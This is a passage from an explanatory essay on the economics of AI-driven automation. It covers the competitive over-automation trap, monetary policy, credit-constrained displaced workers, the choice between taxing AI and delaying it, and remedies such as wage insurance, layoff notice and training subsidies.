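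Suppose ten equal firms sell to the same customers, and a job cut saves one firm 30. The dismissed workers then spend 50 less at the ten firms, or 5 less at each. The firm that made the cut gains 25, but the ten firms together lose 20. The table shows what one firm gains or loses, depending on what it and the other nine do.

| | The other nine don't cut | The other nine cut |
|---|---|---|
| This firm doesn't cut | 0 | −45 |
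| This firm cuts | +25 | −20 |

The firm gains 25 by cutting, whatever the others do. If all ten cut, each ends up 20 worse off than if none had. An agreement not to cut wouldn't hold, because each firm would gain 25 by breaking it. A single firm that owned the whole market would lose the full 50 in sales, so it wouldn't cut.

In an industry of *N* equal firms, a firm automates a task if the saving *s* exceeds *ℓ/N*, where *ℓ* is the spending lost across the market. The firms as a group gain only if *s* exceeds *ℓ*. Each firm bears a smaller share of the loss when there are more firms, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to be worst in industries with many small competitors.

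Cheaper AI doesn't remove the problem if some tasks are harder to automate than others. Suppose AI becomes so cheap that automating a task saves 70 before the cost of fitting it into the firm's work, and that this cost rises steadily from 0 for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest. Each firm would automate 65% of its tasks, stopping when the cost reached 65. The ten firms together would do best if each stopped at 20%.

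#### Where the money goes

The example depends on strong assumptions. The basic model has one industry, identical firms and a single period. Wages are fixed, displaced workers don't replace all their lost income, and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products.

The size of the lost spending matters most. Few people spend half their income on one industry's products, and almost nobody spends that much on accounting. If a dismissed accountant had spent 1 on accounting services instead of 50, the firms would gain 29 from the cut. The trap is plausible only if the industry sells a large part of what people buy.

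When a firm replaces a worker with AI, the money that paid the worker's wage goes to other people in the economy. If the worker earned 100 and the AI costs 70, the AI supplier receives 70, some of which pays its own staff, and the firm's owners or customers keep the other 30. Total spending falls only if these people save more of the money than the worker did and nobody borrows their savings to spend or invest.

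Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate that owners' spending would cancel the problem only if owners spent at least *ℓ/s* of the saving on the same products, where *ℓ* is the lost sales and *s* is the saving. If lost sales are 50 and the saving is 30, owners would have to spend 167% of the saving, which is impossible. If the saving is 70, they would have to spend 71%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also think the problem would be larger in a model with several industries, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in all the others. This reasoning is right about the lost wages, but a full account would also have to include spending by AI suppliers and their staff.

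Lower prices weaken the argument further. In the basic model, firms produce just as much after automating, so the fall in spending lowers prices. The firms earn less, but their customers pay less for the same goods. For a version of the model where AI also raises output, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates the gain in what people can buy. The model shows how competing firms can automate more than is good for their combined profits, but it is much less clear whether they automate more than is good for everyone.

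#### What central banks can do about weak spending

If automation moves income from people who spend it to people who save it, a central bank can lower interest rates to encourage borrowing and investment. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models what happens with and without such a cut. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, while the richest tenth own all the capital and save more as they get richer.

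In the paper's numerical example, automation raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital from 40% to 43% and increases the economy's productive capacity by 10%. If the central bank maintains full employment, output eventually rises by the full 10%. Workers' income falls at first but ends up about 4.5% higher, because the growth in output outweighs their smaller share. If the central bank instead keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, output falls by 7% and workers' income by almost 12%.

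The same technology can therefore cause a boom or a slump, depending on policy. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, and their numbers are only illustrative. But the result is a good reason not to treat weak spending as an unavoidable effect of fast adoption.

Central banks may not be able to maintain full employment alone. Automation can reduce demand for labour so much that full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so real wages fall through higher prices, and the central bank has to accept some inflation. Once the investment boom has passed, it may need an interest rate below zero, which it can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would lower firms' costs and give workers more to spend.

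#### Workers who cannot borrow

Even if total spending holds up, firms may automate too early for the workers they displace. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) studies workers whose earnings fall when AI or another technology takes over their work, and then recover as they move to other jobs. These workers want to borrow against their later income, but banks won't lend them enough.

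Suppose faster automation costs a worker $10 this year and brings them $12 next year. At an interest rate of 5%, next year's $12 is worth about $11.40 today, more than the $10 lost. But a worker who can't borrow and has to pay the rent might value next year's money at only 70% of its face value, which makes the $12 worth $8.40 to them, less than the $10 they lose. Firms discount future profits at the market interest rate and don't account for this.

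Beraja and Zorzi adapted the model to the American economy since 1980, when automation was replacing routine jobs. Without intervention, automation took 16 years to get halfway, but they found that 22 years would have been better. To slow it that much, the government would tax investment in automation at 5%, raise the rate to 7% over ten years, and let it fall to about zero by year 25.

Workers in the automated occupations would gain the equivalent of a permanent 0.80% rise in their consumption. Other current workers would lose the equivalent of 0.19%, and later generations 0.08%. The overall gain would be equivalent to 0.20% of consumption. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), the overall gain was 4%, twenty times as large. The direction of the effect may be right, but an estimate that changes this much between versions is a weak basis for setting a tax.

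### What delay costs

Slowing AI down can mean taxing firms for using it or delaying the technology itself. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) shows that a tax can do good in cases where a delay does harm.

Suppose two tasks each cost 100 when a person does them, while AI can do one for 70 and the other for 98. A 5% tax on AI raises its costs to 73.5 and 102.9. The firm still automates the first task and pays 3.5 in tax, which the government can give to displaced workers. A person keeps the second task, and the economy forgoes a saving of only 2. If AI arrived a year later instead, the economy would lose savings of 32 for that year, and the government would have no tax revenue to give to workers.

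The tax also supports the pay of people who still do work that AI can do. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, employers won't pay them more than the AI would cost, so a tax that makes AI 5% more expensive raises their wages by 5%.

Like Beraja and Zorzi, they tested the idea on routine American jobs such as clerical and factory work. People who held these jobs in 1985 had 16% lower wage growth over the next 22 years than comparable workers. The model matches this gap only if they change occupation very slowly, at 2.7% a year. Without a tax, automation made workers outside the affected jobs about 8% better off and those inside them 1% to 3% worse off.

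The best tax started at 7% to 16%, depending on how well workers could save, borrow and share risks, and then declined. It would have turned the affected workers' loss into a gain, but left everyone else 1 to 2 percentage points worse off. In the versions where people could save, the tax held automation back almost completely for four or five years so that workers could put money aside and look for other work.

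When Lehr and Restrepo modeled the technology itself advancing 50% more slowly, welfare fell by 0.42%, even without a tax. With the best tax in place, faster technology always raised welfare, because the government could still use the tax to slow adoption.

#### How many people a year's delay would help

Delaying adoption is often expensive. Suppose AI would save an industry and its customers $100 million a year and displace 1,000 people, each of whom would earn $20,000 a year less for 15 years. Ignoring discounting, those workers would lose $300 million in total. Waiting a year costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile only if at least a third of them use that year to avoid the loss.

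If 2.7% of the 1,000 workers change occupation in a year and another 2% retire, as Lehr and Restrepo assume, only 47 avoid the pay loss, which saves at most $14 million. A dollar may matter more to someone who has lost a quarter of their pay than to a client who saves a little on fees, but it would have to matter about seven times as much to justify the delay.

Slow movement between occupations is therefore why displaced workers lose so much and also why delay by itself helps few of them. Delay makes more sense for AI that displaces many people and saves little. If the AI in the example saved only $10 million a year, delay would be worthwhile. Delay would also help more if workers knew the adoption date in advance and could afford to retrain.

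A total in money leaves out other harms of waiting. For example, if a delay kept a useful diagnostic tool out of hospitals, doctors would miss diseases they could have found with it.

#### Why AI may not fit these estimates

Lehr and Restrepo assumed that automation cut the cost of routine tasks by about 30% over two decades. AI could be much cheaper and arrive much faster. If a bookkeeper costs $80,000 a year and an AI system costs $10,000, a 10% tax on the system adds only $1,000, which would hardly affect whether a firm replaces the bookkeeper. The tax would have to be about 700% to make the two cost the same.

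The case for delay could be stronger if AI improves quickly. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, slower progress is more likely to be good if workers are slow to change jobs, if their living standards fall far behind other people's, and if most of the improvement in technology comes early. All of these could be true of AI. If AI can do most white-collar work before 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks possible, workers would have almost no time to adjust, and a tax that took several years to pass would come too late.

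With fast progress, each year of waiting would also lose more output. The 0.42% loss is good evidence that slower technological change would have been a mistake in the past, but it isn't enough to tell whether the same is true of AI.

#### Competitors who don't wait

A firm that delays adopting AI may lose clients to one that doesn't. If an accounting firm without AI charges $10,000 for a set of accounts and a rival with AI charges $7,000, the first firm's junior accountants may lose their jobs anyway, along with everyone else there. Telling individual firms to hold back is therefore unlikely to work, even if they would all prefer to slow down.

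A national tax applies equally to domestic competitors but doesn't reach foreign ones. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that it could push adoption abroad, and suggest international coordination or a border charge like those some governments have considered for carbon. A border charge would be hard to apply to bookkeeping, because a client can email its invoices to another country without them passing through customs. The tax would work better where the customer and the work have to be in the same place, as in a hospital ward or a shop.

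Taxing capital in general could also hurt the people it is meant to help. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* calculates which policy workers in the American economy would prefer. It finds that they do best with lower capital taxes and lower transfers while automation is spreading, and higher capital taxes only in the long run. The benefit to workers is small, at 0.7% of consumption. The result applies to a tax on all capital rather than a tax on automation, but it suggests that taxing the owners of machines does not always help workers.

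### Which remedy addresses which problem

Slowing adoption is one response to these costs, but other remedies are often more precise. The table lists several remedies and the problem each suits best.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | Firms ignore costs that fall on workers and other firms | Adoption may move abroad |
| Wage insurance | The next job pays less | People whom no firm hired have no old wage to insure |
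| Training subsidy | Rivals get part of the benefit of training | Trained people still need someone to employ them |
| Notice of layoffs | Workers learn too late to save money or look for work | Lower pay in the next job |
| Lower taxes on labour | Spending is weak and employing people is expensive | The government has to find the money elsewhere |

#### Taxing automation

In the example of the ten firms, a tax of 45 per cut would make each firm account for the sales its cuts take from the other nine, so a cut that saves 30 would no longer be profitable. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, the tax is the only remedy they studied that fully corrects the problem. In their model, a universal basic income helps people live, but neither it nor a tax on profits changes a firm's reasons to automate. Giving workers a share of profits partly corrects the problem.

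The comparison covers only each remedy's effect on firms' lost sales, so it doesn't show that an automation tax is the best policy overall, especially since central banks may be able to deal with weak spending.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as automation. The accounting firm might buy a single AI subscription that helps its seniors and replaces some of its juniors' work. Taxing the subscription would discourage both uses, and most American firms that use AI say they use it only to help people with their tasks. Taxing job cuts instead would give firms a reason to call them something else, or to stop hiring. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think tax authorities could use payroll and purchasing records to estimate how much firms automate.

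Governments have tried or proposed related measures. Beraja and Zorzi report that South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, Nevada put an excise tax on autonomous vehicles, and the parliament of the Swiss canton of Geneva proposed a tax on automated cashiers. They also note that the American tax system favours automation over other investment. Removing that advantage would be simpler than adding a tax, because the government wouldn't have to decide how much to slow AI down.

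#### Insuring wages

Wage insurance temporarily pays a displaced worker part of the difference between the old wage and the new one. If it covers half the difference for two years, an accountant who goes from $80,000 to $60,000 gets $10,000 a year. The money arrives when the worker is least able to borrow, so it addresses the problem Beraja and Zorzi identified.

The insurance could also reduce the problem of lost sales. If it reduced the fall in spending from 50 to 25, a cut that saved 30 would leave the ten firms 5 better off as a group. This assumes that the taxes paying for the insurance don't reduce other people's spending by as much.

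Insurance could be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average worker in an automated occupation to do as much good as their automation tax. In total, that is far more than the United States has budgeted for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose out to imports. But the accountant with a 25% pay loss would lose $20,000 in just one year, so the tax would also do little for each person.

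Identifying whom to compensate is also difficult. Lehr and Restrepo's case for taxing the technology would disappear if a government could pay exactly those who lost out to it. In practice, officials would have to decide whether a bookkeeper lost a job to AI, falling sales or poor work. Trade Adjustment Assistance required a similar judgment, and Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that its payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar that workers lost to import competition. Insuring everyone who loses a long-held job, whatever the reason, would avoid this test but cost more.

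#### Giving notice

Employers usually know about a layoff months before the workers they will dismiss do. Requiring earlier notice gives those workers time to look for jobs and save money while they are still being paid. It also costs less than delaying the technology, because the firm can install and test the system during the notice period.

American federal law already requires most employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a large layoff. That is much shorter than the four or five years of protection in some versions of Lehr and Restrepo's model. Six months' notice would help more, but it might lead employers to hire fewer permanent staff. Notice rules also don't apply when a firm shrinks by not replacing people who leave, as Klarna did.

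#### Paying for training

Braxton and Taska found that displaced workers lose pay because their skills no longer match the jobs on offer, which is a reason to subsidise retraining. But retraining programmes vary widely in their results, so funding more of the same courses may achieve little.

Subsidies for training beginners address the loss of training places, which slower adoption would only postpone. In the earlier example, training a junior was worth 50 to the economy and cost 36, but the employer could recover only 34.7. A subsidy of slightly more than 1.3 would save the place. The government would spend more than that for each place saved, because it would also pay firms that would have trained someone anyway. The accounting firm could still use AI at full speed.

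A training subsidy should pay for results, such as a junior later passing a test without AI, because paying firms for each person they hire would reward those that teach their juniors nothing. The subsidy is worth paying only if the industry will still need senior accountants when the juniors qualify. The case for wage insurance and notice of layoffs doesn't depend on future demand for senior accountants, but neither policy can help a graduate whom no accounting firm has hired.
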